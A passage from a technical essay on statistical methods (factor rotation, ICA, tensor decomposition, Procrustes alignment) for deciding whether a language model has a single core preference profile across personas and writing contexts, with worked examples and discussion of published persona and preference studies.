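The technical personas differ along $(1,0,-1,0)$, which moves value from consoling a friend to helping with maths. The hostile personas differ along $(0,0,-1,1)$, which moves value from consoling a friend to the insult. If the technical direction has no weight in the hostile contexts, the core must lie on the line through the cynic's and the villain's profiles. If the hostile direction has no weight in the technical contexts, the core must also lie on the line through the engineer's and the mathematician's profiles. The two lines meet only at $(1,0,2,-2)$, so this is the core, although no context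 in the table has that profile.

The zeros identify the core because they rule out the shift that made it arbitrary. Moving part of a deviation direction out of the core adds the same number to that direction's weight in every context, so the zeros would become nonzero. Mixing the two directions would also remove the zeros. Cui and Xu prove a general version for correlated factors. With $K$ factors, $K-1$ zeros in a column of weights determine the column up to its scale if the other columns are linearly independent over the contexts with those zeros. In the table $K$ is 3, so each direction needs two zeros, which it has in the other group's contexts. The independence condition means that the two contexts in that group must have different weights, because two contexts with equal weights do not determine a line.

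Identification depends on where the zeros are as well as how many there are. Three uncorrelated factors need at least three zeros, but Cui and Xu show that a second solution can remain when each column has one zero, each in a different row. If two factors have zeros in exactly the same places, the analyst can still rotate one into the other.

A more serious difficulty is that the analyst needs to know which contexts belong together. The same four rows can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each gives a different core.

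| Pairs | Core: maths, poem, consoling, insult |
|---|---|
| Engineer and mathematician; cynic and villain | (1, 0, 2, −2) |
| Engineer and cynic; mathematician and villain | (5, 0, 1, −5) |
| Engineer and villain; mathematician and cynic | (1.8, 0, 0.6, −1.4) |

All three solutions reproduce every cell, because the four profiles lie in one plane and two lines in a plane meet unless they are parallel. The favourite item is consoling a friend under the first pairing and helping with maths under the other two. It would help to add a fifth context, such as a physicist with the profile $(4,0,-1,-2)$, which lies on the line through the engineer and the mathematician. Any split of five contexts into two groups puts at least three in one group, and those three must lie on one line. Only the grouping by profession meets this condition. The hypothesis therefore becomes testable once a group has more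 than the two contexts needed to define its line.

### When a group factor reaches every context

Now suppose that the technical personas are also a little cold, each with a weight of 1 on the hostile direction. The engineer's profile becomes $(2,0,0,-1)$ and the mathematician's $(3,0,-1,-1)$. An analyst who still assumes that the hostile direction is absent from technical contexts will find the lines meeting at $(1,0,1,-1)$. The fit is still perfect, but this "core" is the cynic's profile. An analyst who drops the false assumption again cannot identify a unique core, because any amount of the hostile direction can move between the core and the weights.

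*Structured Latent Factor Analysis for Large-scale Data* (2017) shows that, when there are many variables, a factor can be identifiable even if every variable it affects is also affected by another factor. It is not identifiable if the same other factor affects almost all of those variables. In the original table, the core always appears with another factor, but that factor is the technical direction in one group and the hostile direction in the other.

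Personas may well break this condition. In *The Assistant Axis*, roles were spread along the whole of the main direction of difference. If preferences vary in the same way, at least one deviation direction affects nearly every persona. Narrower changes to the prompt are more likely to meet the condition. For example, a change of language might affect preferences about particular countries, while a change of writing task might affect other preferences. A researcher could choose contexts on this basis.

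The analyst can also use the zero pattern to test the view that the default assistant is the core. If neither the technical nor the hostile direction affects the default, its profile should be at the point where the two lines meet. The analyst can compute that point from the other contexts alone and compare it with the default's profile. A match would be much better evidence for the default anchor than the anchor's own perfect fit.

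Some methods infer the pattern of zeros from the data. Kim and Zhou (2023), in *Structure Learning of Latent Factors via Clique Search on Correlation Thresholded Graphs*, link two variables whenever their correlation exceeds a threshold, then look for sets in which every pair is linked and at least one member belongs to no other such set. They prove that these sets correspond to the factors if each factor has at least one variable that it alone affects, and if variables that share a factor correlate more strongly than variables that don't.

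This approach won't find a core that reaches every context, because every pair of contexts would share a factor and they would all end up in a single set. No context would reflect a group factor alone. *Exact Exploratory Bi-factor Analysis* (2024) avoids the problem by keeping one factor for all the variables and estimating which variables belong to each of the other factors. Its identifiability conditions also rule out group factors so highly correlated that their correlation matrix is degenerate. However, the method assumes that a universal factor exists, so an analyst who uses it will always obtain one.

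### Simple structure and varimax

Louis Thurstone, whose model of choice appeared earlier, proposed a less specific hypothesis than a list of zeros. He suggested choosing the axes that give the factor matrix as many zeros as possible, wherever they fall, and called the result *simple structure*. He found the axes by hand and judged them partly from plots. In 1958 Henry Kaiser introduced *varimax*, which lets a computer do this with a formula. Applied to the context weights $a_{ck}$ of $C$ contexts, varimax chooses the rotation that maximises

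$$v=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}a_{ck}^{4}-\Big(\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}a_{ck}^{2}\Big)^{2}\right].$$

The expression in brackets is the variance of the squared weights in one column. It is large when a factor is strong in a few contexts and nearly absent from the rest.

If a core has weight 1 in every context, its squared weights don't vary, so its column contributes zero to the varimax criterion, the lowest possible value. Take four contexts in which the core has weights $(1,1,1,1)$ and a single deviation direction has weights $(1,1,-1,-1)$. The criterion is then 0. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the columns $(\sqrt2,\sqrt2,0,0)$ and $(0,0,\sqrt2,\sqrt2)$, which raise the criterion to its maximum of 2. Varimax therefore replaces the core and the deviation with two separate characters. The rotation doesn't change the fit, so the core is lost only because the criterion disfavors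 a universal factor.

The analyst can avoid this by setting the core aside and rotating only the deviation directions, but that rotation leaves the core unchanged. Alternatively, the analyst can rotate the factors' values on the items so that each factor concerns few items. This second rotation might preserve a core that consisted of a strong dislike of a few harmful tasks, but probably not one that ranked all 500 tasks.

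Rohe and Zeng (2020) argue in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* that rotation can help identify the true factors unless they are normally distributed. For decades, textbooks had described rotation as an aid to interpretation that could not reveal anything true, since all rotations fit equally well. Rohe and Zeng use James Clerk Maxwell's result that independent variables keep the same joint distribution under every rotation only if they are normal. If the factors are independent and have any other distribution, the data therefore contain some information about the correct axes.

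Their theorem assumes that the rows of the weight matrix are drawn independently from the same distribution. Within a row, the weights on different factors must be independent of one another and *leptokurtic*, which roughly means that extreme values are more common than under a normal distribution. Formally, the average fourth power of a weight's deviation from its mean, divided by the square of its variance, must exceed 3. Given the whole distribution, varimax then recovers the true factors, except for their order and signs.

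Rohe and Zeng also connect this condition to Thurstone's zeros, because any variable that equals zero with probability above 5/6, but is not always zero, is leptokurtic. They illustrate the method with the words in 300,000 *New York Times* articles. Plots of the principal components against each other show streaks radiating from the centre at an angle to the axes, and varimax rotates the axes to line up with the streaks.

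A persona study would meet the 5/6 condition if only a few personas had a non-zero weight on almost every deviation direction. With the sixteen contexts of Gilg and colleagues, the limit would be two per direction. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so weaker sparsity can also be enough to identify the core. But a broad direction from helpful to hostile, with personas spread evenly along it, would not qualify.

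Even where the theorem applies, it does not identify a core whose weight is the same everywhere, because Rohe and Zeng assume that every factor has variance and a constant has none. They also centre the matrix first, because uncentred factors with non-zero means are not at right angles, so a rotation could not recover them. An optional last step restores the factors' means, but there is no separate intercept, so in their model the average profile is a combination of the same factors that account for the differences.

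Sparsity could still identify the core once the directions are known. If, for each direction, more than half of the contexts have a weight of exactly zero, any other choice of core would produce fewer zeros. The core would then be the profile from which contexts depart least often. This resembles majority voting, so adding enough copies of the villain could change the result. In the grouped example, extra copies of the villain would not move either line.

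Varimax keeps the factors uncorrelated. An *oblique rotation* allows them to correlate, which suits personas better, since a prompt that makes a character hostile may well make it careless too. Cui and Xu quote Thurstone, who saw no more reason to require mental traits to be uncorrelated than to require it of height and weight. But allowing correlation makes identification harder. By Cui and Xu's count, five correlated factors need at least 20 zeros, compared with 10 for five uncorrelated ones. Kim and Zhou add that the many rotation procedures typically give different solutions.

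### Varimax in a study of agent traits

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, used varimax to describe how models behave as agents. They collected 345,667 published records of agent runs and analysed 27,803 of them, from 80 models. They computed up to 318 features of each run, covering the agent's actions (such as how often it planned) and its language. They adjusted each feature for the type of task and the software in which the model ran, then kept the 79 that were stable within a task, distinguished models consistently across tasks and varied enough between models.

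Separate analyses of the 31 features of action and the 48 features of language gave two factors for action, named *planful* and *deliberate*, and four for language, named *talkative*, *responsible*, *energetic* and *absolutist*. The factor scores seem to capture something different from what models report about themselves. For example, the energetic factor correlated at only 0.07 with self-reported extraversion.

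Planful and deliberate account for 43% and 35% of the variance in the features of action. Any other orthogonal rotation would also account for 78% in total, but would divide it differently and might suggest different names for the factors. Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis twelve times, leaving out one type of task each time, and describe the factors as stable, with absolutist the least so. This is good evidence that varimax gives similar axes when the tasks change, but it doesn't show that those axes are the true ones, because another rotation criterion might give different axes just as reliably. For varimax to find the true axes, the features' loadings would have to meet the conditions of Rohe and Zeng, with most features reflecting only one factor.

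The separate analyses also impose zeros that prevent any factor from affecting both actions and language, so a single disposition behind both would have appeared as two factors. Because the study is designed to find traits that distinguish models, its last filter removes any behaviour common to all 80.

### Independent factors

*Independent component analysis* (ICA) also assumes that the factors are independent, but otherwise requires only that they are not normally distributed. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews the theory, whose main result dates from the 1950s. ICA was designed for problems such as separating signals that have been mixed in a set of recordings.

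Suppose that each context has a weight of either 1 or −1 on each of two deviation directions, and that the two weights are independent. The possible pairs of weights form the corners of a square when plotted. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, one of the new weights in each context is zero and the other is $\sqrt2$ or $-\sqrt2$. The new weights are still uncorrelated, but they are no longer independent, because whenever one is zero, the other is not. ICA would therefore not select the rotated axes. Varimax would select them, because the original weights have lighter tails than a normal distribution and so violate its condition. If both weights were normal, the plot would look the same after any rotation, and neither method could identify the original axes. In practice, ICA often searches for the least normal combinations of the data, because a sum of independent quantities tends to be closer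 to normal than its parts.

If the analyst treats the contexts as the independent draws, this does not identify the core. Adding a constant to the weights on one direction leaves them independent of the weights on the others, so independence cannot rule out such a shift. Hyvärinen and colleagues assume that the components have mean zero, which sets the anchor by convention. There are also usually few contexts. In a normal sample, kurtosis has a standard error of roughly $\sqrt{24/n}$, which is about 1.2 for 16 contexts. The normal value is 3, so only a large departure from it would be detectable.

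If the items are the draws, there may be 500 draws, and the standard error falls to about 0.2. The hypothesis is then that an item's value on the core is independent of its value on any deviation direction. This does rule out the shift, because subtracting part of a deviation direction from the core would make the two dependent. Even the weaker assumption that they are uncorrelated would rule it out. When the rows average zero, the only core uncorrelated with the deviation directions is the point nearest zero, one of the three anchors in the earlier example. Independence is therefore a reason to choose that anchor, and the analyst can test whether independence holds there, because two profiles can be uncorrelated and still clearly dependent.

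The hypothesis looks doubtful for personas. Harmful tasks are probably among those the default assistant dislikes most, and also among those where a villain prompt changes its preferences most. An item's value on the core would then predict how much personas disagree about it. Also, if the default assistant has the core profile and the core is uncorrelated with every deviation direction, every other persona must correlate positively with the default, because they share only the core. But Gilg and colleagues found a correlation of −0.15 between the default and the evil persona. Unless that small negative value is noise, either the default in their data is not the core or the core is not independent of the deviations.

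This form of ICA also assumes that factors add together. A persona that changed the model's preferences only when the user seemed vulnerable, for example, would not simply add a profile to the core. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that if factors can combine in any smooth way, independence does not identify them, whatever their distributions, because an analyst can always construct other independent components. Extra information, such as how the components change over time, can make them identifiable again.

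Analysts who work directly with yes-or-no choices may also not know the distribution of the context weights. *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions* (Cui and Xu, 2026) proves that when this distribution is unrestricted, exact identifiability fails for almost every set of parameters, because a change in the distribution can offset a small change in the parameters. But the ambiguity shrinks faster than any power of the number of variables, so it should matter little with hundreds of items. The result still leaves the choice of core open, because it fixes the average weights at zero by convention and treats all rotations of the factors as equivalent.

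### Several models at once

A researcher can also put the same questions, under the same personas, to several models. The data then form a three-way array, with a response matrix for each model. If all the models share the same factors and context weights but express each factor in different proportions, the cell for context $c$, item $j$ and model $m$ is

$$y_{cjm}=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ck}\,f_{kj}\,g_{mk}+e_{cjm},$$

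where $g_{mk}$ is how strongly model $m$ expresses factor $k$.

Take the earlier example with three characters as the first model. Its profiles have the form $(t,0,1,-1-t)$, with $t$ equal to 3 for the default assistant, 2 for the cynic and −2 for the evil character. A second invented model gives these values:

| Context | Help with maths | Write a poem | Console a friend | Write an insult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
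| Default assistant | 6 | 0 | 2 | −8 |
| Cynic | 5 | 0 | 2 | −7 |
| Evil character | 1 | 0 | 2 | −3 |

Consoling a friend is worth twice as much in every context of the second model, so if the factors are the same, the second model must express the core twice as strongly. If the core is at position $t$, the default, the cynic and the evil character have these weights on the deviation direction $(1,0,0,-1)$:

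- In the first model, the weights are $3-t$, $2-t$ and $-2-t$.
- In the second model, the weights are $6-2t$, $5-2t$ and $1-2t$.

The assumption requires the second list to be a constant multiple of the first. This happens only at $t=3$, where both lists are 0, −1 and −5. The core is therefore $(3,0,1,-4)$, the default assistant's profile. The second model expresses this core twice as strongly as the first and the deviation equally strongly. Identifying the anchor required data from the second model because the first model's data could not determine it alone.

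Joseph Kruskal gave a general condition for uniqueness, which Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, state in their survey. It uses the *k-rank* of a matrix, the largest number $k$ such that every set of $k$ columns is linearly independent. For three-way data with $K$ factors, the decomposition is unique, apart from the factors' order and scale, if

$$k_{\text{contexts}}+k_{\text{items}}+k_{\text{models}}\ \ge\ 2K+2.$$

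In the example each k-rank is 2, so the sum is 6, the minimum that Kruskal's condition requires for two factors. If the second model had doubled both factors, its table would be a scaled copy of the first. The k-rank for models would then be 1, and the anchor would be arbitrary again. Kruskal's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so factors can sometimes be identified even when the sum is too low.

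This approach has an advantage over zero restrictions and varimax because the analyst doesn't need to assume that any factor has the same weight in every context, so if one does, that is a finding. But the condition fails if two profiles each have constant weight across contexts, because their columns of context weights are then proportional and the k-rank for contexts is 1. The decomposition could not separate those two profiles.

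The assumption about models is also demanding. In the example, the evil character must depart from the default five times as far as the cynic does in both models. Yet developers train their models differently, so the instruction "play a cynic" may have different effects on different models. The models must also share the same factors but express them in clearly different proportions. Mazeika and colleagues report that capable models have similar utilities, which makes shared factors more plausible, but if models become too alike, the array contains little more information than a single matrix. Tarasov and colleagues also note that some arrays have no best approximation with a given number of factors, and that finding the smallest number of factors that reproduces an array exactly is computationally intractable in general.

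### When shared and group-specific factors trade places

*Multi-study factor analysis* addresses a similar problem when the data come from several studies, such as measurements of the same genes in different groups of patients. It divides the covariance between variables in each study into a part common to all the studies and a part specific to that one. An analyst could treat groups of contexts as the studies, for example writing tasks and personas. For group $g$, the covariance matrix of the items across contexts is

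$$\Sigma_g=\Phi\Phi^{\top}+\Lambda_g\Lambda_g^{\top}+\Psi_g,$$

where $\Phi$ contains the shared factors, $\Lambda_g$ the factors specific to the group, and $\Psi_g$ the unique variances of the items.

The formula doesn't prevent a factor from moving between $\Phi$ and the $\Lambda_g$, a problem known as *information switching*. Suppose contexts vary along the same direction in both groups, with a variance of 4 among the writing tasks and 9 among the personas. The analyst can call 4 of the variance in each group shared, which leaves 0 specific to writing tasks and 5 specific to personas. Calling 1 shared would leave 3 and 8, and calling nothing shared would leave 4 and 9. All three descriptions give the same covariance matrices.

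One remedy is to require that no direction appear in every group's specific part. In this example the shared variance must then be 4, because any smaller amount would leave the direction in both specific parts. This is a reasonable way to define "shared", but it makes the shared variance depend on which groups the researcher included. If a third group, say of languages, did not vary along that direction, the shared variance would fall to zero.

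Like PCA on centred columns, the method also leaves out the average profile, so writing tasks and personas might share a factor that runs from kind to cruel even if they have no preferences in common. To study the core, the analyst would have to add the item means to the model, which would again require choosing an anchor.

### Which factor is the core

When their assumptions hold, these methods can return a unique set of factors, but the factors are unlabeled. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that ICA does not even define the order of the components. Neither does a three-way decomposition, so someone still has to decide which factor, if any, is the model's core.

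Suppose an analyst finds two factors and has good reason to believe both are correct. One is a slight preference for short tasks, with the same weight in every context. The other is a strong aversion to harming people, present in every context except the villain's. If a core profile is defined as something present to the same degree everywhere, the preference for short tasks is the core. An auditor would probably say that the aversion to harm is far more important and that the villain is an exception to it. The data can't settle which factor is the core, because both answers are based on the same factors and weights.

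A factor can also appear in every context for reasons unrelated to preferences. If the model tends to choose whichever option has the shorter description, the same items will score higher under every persona. A bifactor model would correctly identify this habit as a universal factor.

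## The view that no single core should be reported

Analysts who disagree about the core can still make all the same predictions. The three anchors gave the same predictions for the default assistant, the cynic and the evil character, and would do so for any new character whose position on the line was known. The choice of core therefore can't improve a forecast, so an analyst could reasonably report none.

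The best argument for this position is that researchers only ever observe a language model's preferences in some context, because the model chooses only in response to a prompt and every prompt sets a context. For example, they can observe how a model chooses when it is writing a news article or playing a cynic. On this view, a preference belongs to a model in a context, and a core is a summary that an analyst computes from such preferences. The summary may match none of them, just as the average of the coding tool's and the companion app's preferences matches neither.

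This view is compatible with the preferences being real. A model might reliably choose one of two tasks when writing news articles and the other when writing Reddit posts. Both preferences would be stable, but there might be no fact about which task the model prefers apart from those contexts. An auditor who knows where a company will use the model can measure its preferences there. Otherwise, the auditor needs to find out how much the preferences could change between contexts, and a single profile doesn't contain that information.

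### Preferences across writing tasks

The most direct evidence comes from Trhlik and colleagues. They objected that earlier robustness checks had varied only incidental features of the prompt, such as phrasing and the order of the options. They chose writing tasks over personas because a writing task doesn't tell the model to be somebody else. They tested Llama at 8 and 70 billion parameters, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model made 126,000 choices between countries and 122,500 between outcomes, for over 1.2 million choices in total.

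The country questions asked, for example, which of two countries had better vibes, cooler people or a higher life expectancy. For each model and each of six such traits, the researchers tested whether choices differed between each pair of the five contexts. They differed significantly in 37% of the 300 comparisons. For the larger Llama, changing the context made a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons. The researchers also repeated the experiment on that model with paraphrased instructions and at other temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly a model samples its words). Paraphrasing made a significant difference in 3 of 30 comparisons and temperature in 8 of 150, which is about what chance would produce.

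They fitted utilities for the outcomes separately in each context. The rank correlation between contexts averaged 0.96 over the 50 outcomes, and nuclear war and mass extinction ranked near the bottom in every context. But 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

A correlation of 0.96 is weaker evidence of stable preferences than it sounds. Suppose that the 50 outcomes fall into five tiers of ten. The order of the tiers never changes, but each context shuffles the outcomes within every tier at random. The expected rank correlation between two contexts is then

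$$1-\frac{10^2-1}{50^2-1}\approx 0.96.$$

The real rankings were more orderly than this. Among the 14 outcomes about human lives, which differ only in region and in whether they avert a death or add a year of life, the correlation between contexts averaged 0.88. For the two contexts that disagreed most, it averaged 0.71 across the five models. Some rankings still changed with context. When Claude was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI system from replicating and modifying itself above preventing one death in a given world region, for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

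The headline figure, 2.47, measures how much the exchange rates between outcomes vary across contexts. For each pair of outcomes, the researchers divided one utility by the other in each of the five contexts, then divided the largest ratio by the smallest. They took the median over all pairs for each of the five models, then averaged the medians. The medians range from 1.69 for the smaller Llama to 3.68 for Claude.

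These ratios are more fragile than the rankings because they depend on the outcome fixed at zero, "no change". Suppose two outcomes are worth 2 and 1 in one context. In another context, the value of "no change" is one point lower and everything else is the same, so the two outcomes are worth 3 and 2. The exchange rate has fallen from 2 to 1.5, although the gap between the outcomes is still 1. Something like this may have happened with Mistral, which strongly disfavoured "no change" when writing a Reddit post.

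Sampling error would also push the ratio of largest to smallest above 1, even if preferences never changed. The checks on paraphrasing and temperature used the country questions, so they don't show how much of the 2.47 is due to noise. The figure also depends on letting the model reason first. When Qwen3 had to answer immediately, its median fell from 2.33 to 1.36. Answering immediately had the opposite effect on the country questions, where the larger Llama's significant differences rose from 22 to 41 of 60. Context therefore matters under both procedures, but the size of its effect on exchange rates is uncertain.

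### The neutral prompt as a context

The neutral condition, which had no writing task, still gave the models a context. Its prompt, which Trhlik and colleagues give on their website, told the model to write a comparison and declare which option it preferred. The models responded with formal, heavily hedged reasoning. All five also ranked countries of the Global North higher in this condition than on average across contexts. In the utility experiment, the neutral ranking differed from the others by about 2.7 places on average, compared with 3.0 for the Reddit post and 2.3 for each of the other three contexts.

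Trhlik and colleagues conclude that the neutral prompt is one framing among several and often an outlier. The first claim is well supported, but the second is less so, since 2.7 is not far from 2.3. In a separate experiment, nine models wrote free text that the researchers scored for emotion and personality. The video script was the outlier in that experiment, and the neutral condition was among the most typical.

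This evidence is a problem for anyone who treats the neutral prompt as a baseline without giving a reason. It is less of a problem for advocates of the default assistant, who choose that context because of whose preferences it expresses and don't need it to be typical. Gilg and colleagues also found that the default can be stable under a small change. When they told Gemma that it was a helpful assistant, its utilities on 200 tasks correlated at 0.975 with its utilities without a persona prompt.

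A model that writes a Reddit post may only be predicting the preference such a post would contain, just as it may when it answers a survey under a persona. Trhlik and colleagues did not separate this explanation from a change in the model's own preferences, and they argue that their conclusion holds regardless of the cause. They are right when it comes to predicting what the model will choose, but the cause matters a great deal for deciding whether the model has preferences of its own.

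### Preferences across personas

Personas change a model's preferences much more than writing tasks do. After picking their seven personas, Gilg and colleagues measured each one's utilities again over 6,000 tasks. Most correlations were weakly positive. The highest was 0.51, between the mathematician and a power-seeking strategist. The lowest was −0.27, between a slacker and the evil persona. The evil persona's correlation with the default assistant was −0.146. If a model had one set of preferences that it expressed in every role, we would expect much higher correlations.

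The study's design makes the correlations between personas lower than they would be for typical personas. Gilg and colleagues wanted personas that differed, so they grouped their original candidates by measured preferences and took one from each group. They treated a correlation above 0.75 as a sign that two personas were redundant. The prompts also state preferences. The slacker's prompt describes an aversion to effort, and the mathematician's describes creative writing as a waste of time. Low correlations between such personas show that Gemma adopts the preferences it is told to have, but they reveal less about preferences that the prompt doesn't mention.

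Some of those preferences do seem to carry over. The slacker persona has a prompt that is only about effort, yet its three least preferred tasks were all harmful requests, as were the default assistant's. Of the original fifteen personas, only the evil one had utilities that correlated negatively with the default's.

Gilg and colleagues found no clear attractor independent of persona, but they looked for one only in the probes' predictions, so their result doesn't rule out a common component in these utilities.

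### What weak correlations allow

Two personas can correlate weakly and still share an important preference. Suppose that a share $p$ of the tasks are harmful, and that every persona values harmful tasks less than the others by the same average amount $g$. Within each group of tasks, the utilities have variance $s^2$ and are unrelated from one persona to the next. The correlation between two personas is then

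$$r=\frac{p(1-p)g^2}{p(1-p)g^2+s^2}.$$

About a tenth of the tasks in Gilg and colleagues' pool came from BailBench, a source of harmful requests. With $p=0.1$, a gap of $g=2$ and $s=1$, the correlation is only 0.26. But harmful and other tasks still differ by an average of two standard deviations in every persona, which an auditor would want to know. This gap is an invariant contrast because it has the same value in every context.

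Such contrasts always exist in a large matrix, so finding some is uninformative by itself. With seven personas and 6,000 tasks, at least 5,993 independent contrasts have the same value in all seven contexts, even if the profiles are random numbers. Most of these would no longer hold if the researcher added an eighth persona. A contrast is informative if the researcher specified it beforehand, or if it also holds in a context that was not used to find it.

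A broad ordering is a weaker finding than an invariant contrast, because the gaps between items may change as long as their order doesn't. It is still useful in disputes over the core. If one item ranks above another in every context, it also ranks above it in every weighted average of those contexts. People who take the core to be the average and people who take it to be the default assistant must then agree on the order, whatever weights they use. Many orderings probably hold across the writing tasks, such as a cure for Alzheimer's disease ranking above a nuclear war. Many of these no longer hold when the evil persona is included, so a claim about a shared ordering should always list the contexts it covers.

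### What to report in place of a core

An analyst who declines to report a core can still report everything about the preferences that the data determine. One procedure has five steps:

1. Estimate the surface on which the contexts' profiles lie, for a stated number of factors.
2. Repeat the estimate on resampled data and measure the angles between the resulting spaces.
3. Align the solutions and compare their factors, giving the results both before and after alignment.
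4. List the invariant contrasts that can be interpreted, with their values and the contexts in which they held.
5. Give each item's range of core values over all the anchors that the analyst considers defensible.

The analyst can first run a PCA on the column-centred matrix. The leading components span the directions of deviation from the average profile, which is only a reference point for describing the surface.

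The second step needs a measure that ignores the choice of axes. Suppose that two resamples each give $m$ deviation directions. Put them in the columns of two matrices, $F$ and $G$, with one row per item, and make the columns of each matrix orthonormal. The singular values of $F^{\top}G$ are the cosines of the *principal angles* between the two spaces:

$$F^{\top}G = Q D P^{\top}, \qquad D=\operatorname{diag}(\cos\theta_1,\dots,\cos\theta_m).$$

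The first angle is the smallest that any direction in one space makes with any direction in the other. The second is the smallest among directions at right angles to the first pair, and so on. Rotating the columns of $F$ or $G$ changes $Q$ or $P$ but not the angles.

Suppose one resample gives hostility and carelessness as two directions, and another gives their sum and difference, rescaled to length one. Each factor in the second resample is at 45 degrees to hostility or its reverse, so the factors look unstable. But both principal angles are zero, because the two resamples give the same plane. *A latent factor model with a mixture of sparse and dense factors* (2013), a paper on gene expression, uses a measure with a similar purpose, which compares the spaces underlying two dense solutions so that rotation, scaling and the number of factors don't affect the result.

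The analyst can draw new answers from the same contexts, which measures sampling error, or draw new sets of contexts, which measures how much the surface depends on the contexts the study included. The items must stay the same because the directions are lists of item values. Whether the choice of items matters is a separate question, which Gilg and colleagues examined by dropping one of their five sources of tasks at a time and refitting the default assistant's utilities. For the remaining tasks, the correlations between the new and old utilities ranged from 0.931 to 0.990.

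Principal angles describe only the orientation of the surface. If the value of consoling a friend rose by one point in every context, the deviation directions and the angles would stay the same. The change would appear in the invariant contrasts, which is one reason to report them along with the angles.

### Aligning factors

To compare individual factors, the analyst first has to match them up. *Procrustes rotation*, as *Measuring the Stability of Learned Features* (2021) describes it, finds the rotation $R$ that brings one table of factors as close as possible to another:

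$$\min_{R}\ \lVert F-GR\rVert^2 \quad\text{with } R^{\top}R=I.$$

With the decomposition above, the solution is $R=PQ^{\top}$. For many resamples, a generalised version rotates each solution towards a common average, recomputes the average and repeats.

The usual measure of similarity between two matched factors $x$ and $y$ is *Tucker's congruence coefficient*:

$$\phi=\frac{\sum_j x_jy_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j x_j^2\,\sum_j y_j^2}}.$$

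Tucker's congruence coefficient is the cosine of the angle between two factors, so a value of 1 means that they are proportional. Psychologists have used it to compare the personality structures of groups of chimpanzees. *On Great Ape Personality Structure* recommends it and gives conventional cut-offs, with 0.85 to 0.94 indicating fair similarity and 0.95 or more indicating that the factors are equal. *A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching* notes that proposed cut-offs range from 0.80 to 0.95 and are mostly rules of thumb.

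Two factors can have high congruence even when a few items have quite different loadings. *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R* therefore denies that congruence tests whether the sizes of the loadings agree between samples, while *On Great Ape Personality Structure* holds that it does. If 500 tasks have loadings of equal size and ten of them reverse their signs, the congruence is still 0.96, which supports the primer. Those ten could be the tasks an auditor cares about most, so the analyst should also publish the differences for each item.

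### How alignment can hide instability

Procrustes rotation chooses $R$ to make the factors agree, so some of the agreement it finds is its own product. For orthonormal factors the effect is exact. After alignment, the table of congruences between the two sets is

$$F^{\top}GR = QDP^{\top}PQ^{\top}=QDQ^{\top},$$

and its diagonal entries, which belong to the matched factors, add up to $\cos\theta_1+\dots+\cos\theta_m$. The average congruence after alignment is therefore the average cosine of the principal angles. It depends only on the two spaces and contains no information about whether the original factors agreed. In the example with hostility and carelessness, the congruences are about 0.71 in size before alignment and exactly 1 afterwards.

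An analyst who claims that varimax or a pattern of zeros identifies the true axes should therefore compare the factors across resamples before aligning them, matching only their order and signs. If congruence is low before alignment and high after it, the factor space is stable across resamples but the axes are not.

Even unrelated spaces can look similar after alignment. If two spaces of $m$ dimensions are oriented at random among $J$ items, the average squared cosine of their principal angles is $m/J$. Five factors give a typical cosine of about 0.71 on ten items and 0.10 on 500 items, so a benchmark from one study may be wrong for another. *The Main Dimensions of Sport Personality Traits* compared components from random halves of its sample after Procrustes rotation and required a congruence of at least 0.75, citing earlier work in which values up to about 0.73 could be due to sampling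 error. Only its two-component and four-component solutions fully met this standard. For a response matrix, an analyst can get a suitable benchmark by shuffling the item labels in one solution many times and realigning it each time.

More flexible alignments make the problem worse. *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026) studies methods for matching brain recordings from different people. Nobody knows how much structure people share in real recordings, so the paper tests the methods on artificial data with a known level of agreement. One result was an agreement of 0.837, which would have looked like a successful alignment but was not. The paper concludes that a flexible enough mapping can raise measured agreement above the true level. A rotation is less flexible than an arbitrary linear map, which is a good reason to prefer it, but it still has $m(m-1)/2$ angles to adjust.

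The alignment should not include the core itself. In the example with three characters, the congruence between the default core and the core nearest zero is only 0.24. If the alignment can mix the core with the deviation direction, it can turn one core exactly into the other, and the congruence becomes 1. That would remove the disagreement about the anchor that the analyst wanted to measure.

Congruence is an unreliable measure of agreement between cores, even if no single core is reported. The default profile $(3,0,1,-4)$ and the average profile $(1,0,1,-2)$ have a congruence of 0.96, which is high enough to count as equality under the usual cut-off. Yet help with maths is the clear favourite only in the default profile.

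### Ranges over anchors

The last step replaces the single core with a range. The analyst lists the defensible anchors, computes the core under each, and reports the lowest and highest values for each item. The table shows these ranges for the three characters, first with the three anchors discussed earlier and then with every weighted average of the contexts.

| Item | Three anchors | Any weighted average |
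|---|---|---|
| Help with maths | −0.5 to 3 | −2 to 3 |
| Write a poem | 0 | 0 |
| Console a friend | 1 | 1 |
| Write an insult | −4 to −0.5 | −4 to 1 |

If the analyst accepts any weighted average across contexts, an item's range runs from its lowest fitted value in any context to its highest. To include sampling error, the analyst can compute this range in every resample and widen the reported range accordingly.

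Ranges for single items can understate how much the data determine. If one item ranges from 0 to 3 and another from 1 to 4, their order looks uncertain, yet the second might be one point higher than the first under every anchor. The analyst should therefore also give ranges for the comparisons that matter most, such as the gap between harmful and harmless tasks.

Somebody still has to decide which anchors are defensible, so a critic could say that the view only moves the arbitrary choice from the core to the list of anchors. A defender can reply that the list is public and readers can shorten it. A reader convinced by the case for the default assistant can use only the result for that anchor, and one who thinks a villain prompt is irrelevant can drop that context and recompute the ranges. The analyst should settle the list before seeing the results, since adding or removing one extreme anchor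 can change whether a range includes zero.

The procedure allows a single profile where the ranges are narrow, as they probably would be across the rewordings and translations that Mazeika and colleagues tested. Many tasks would have wide ranges across Gilg and colleagues' personas, and a single number for each task would hide most of the variation.

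## How many factors to retain

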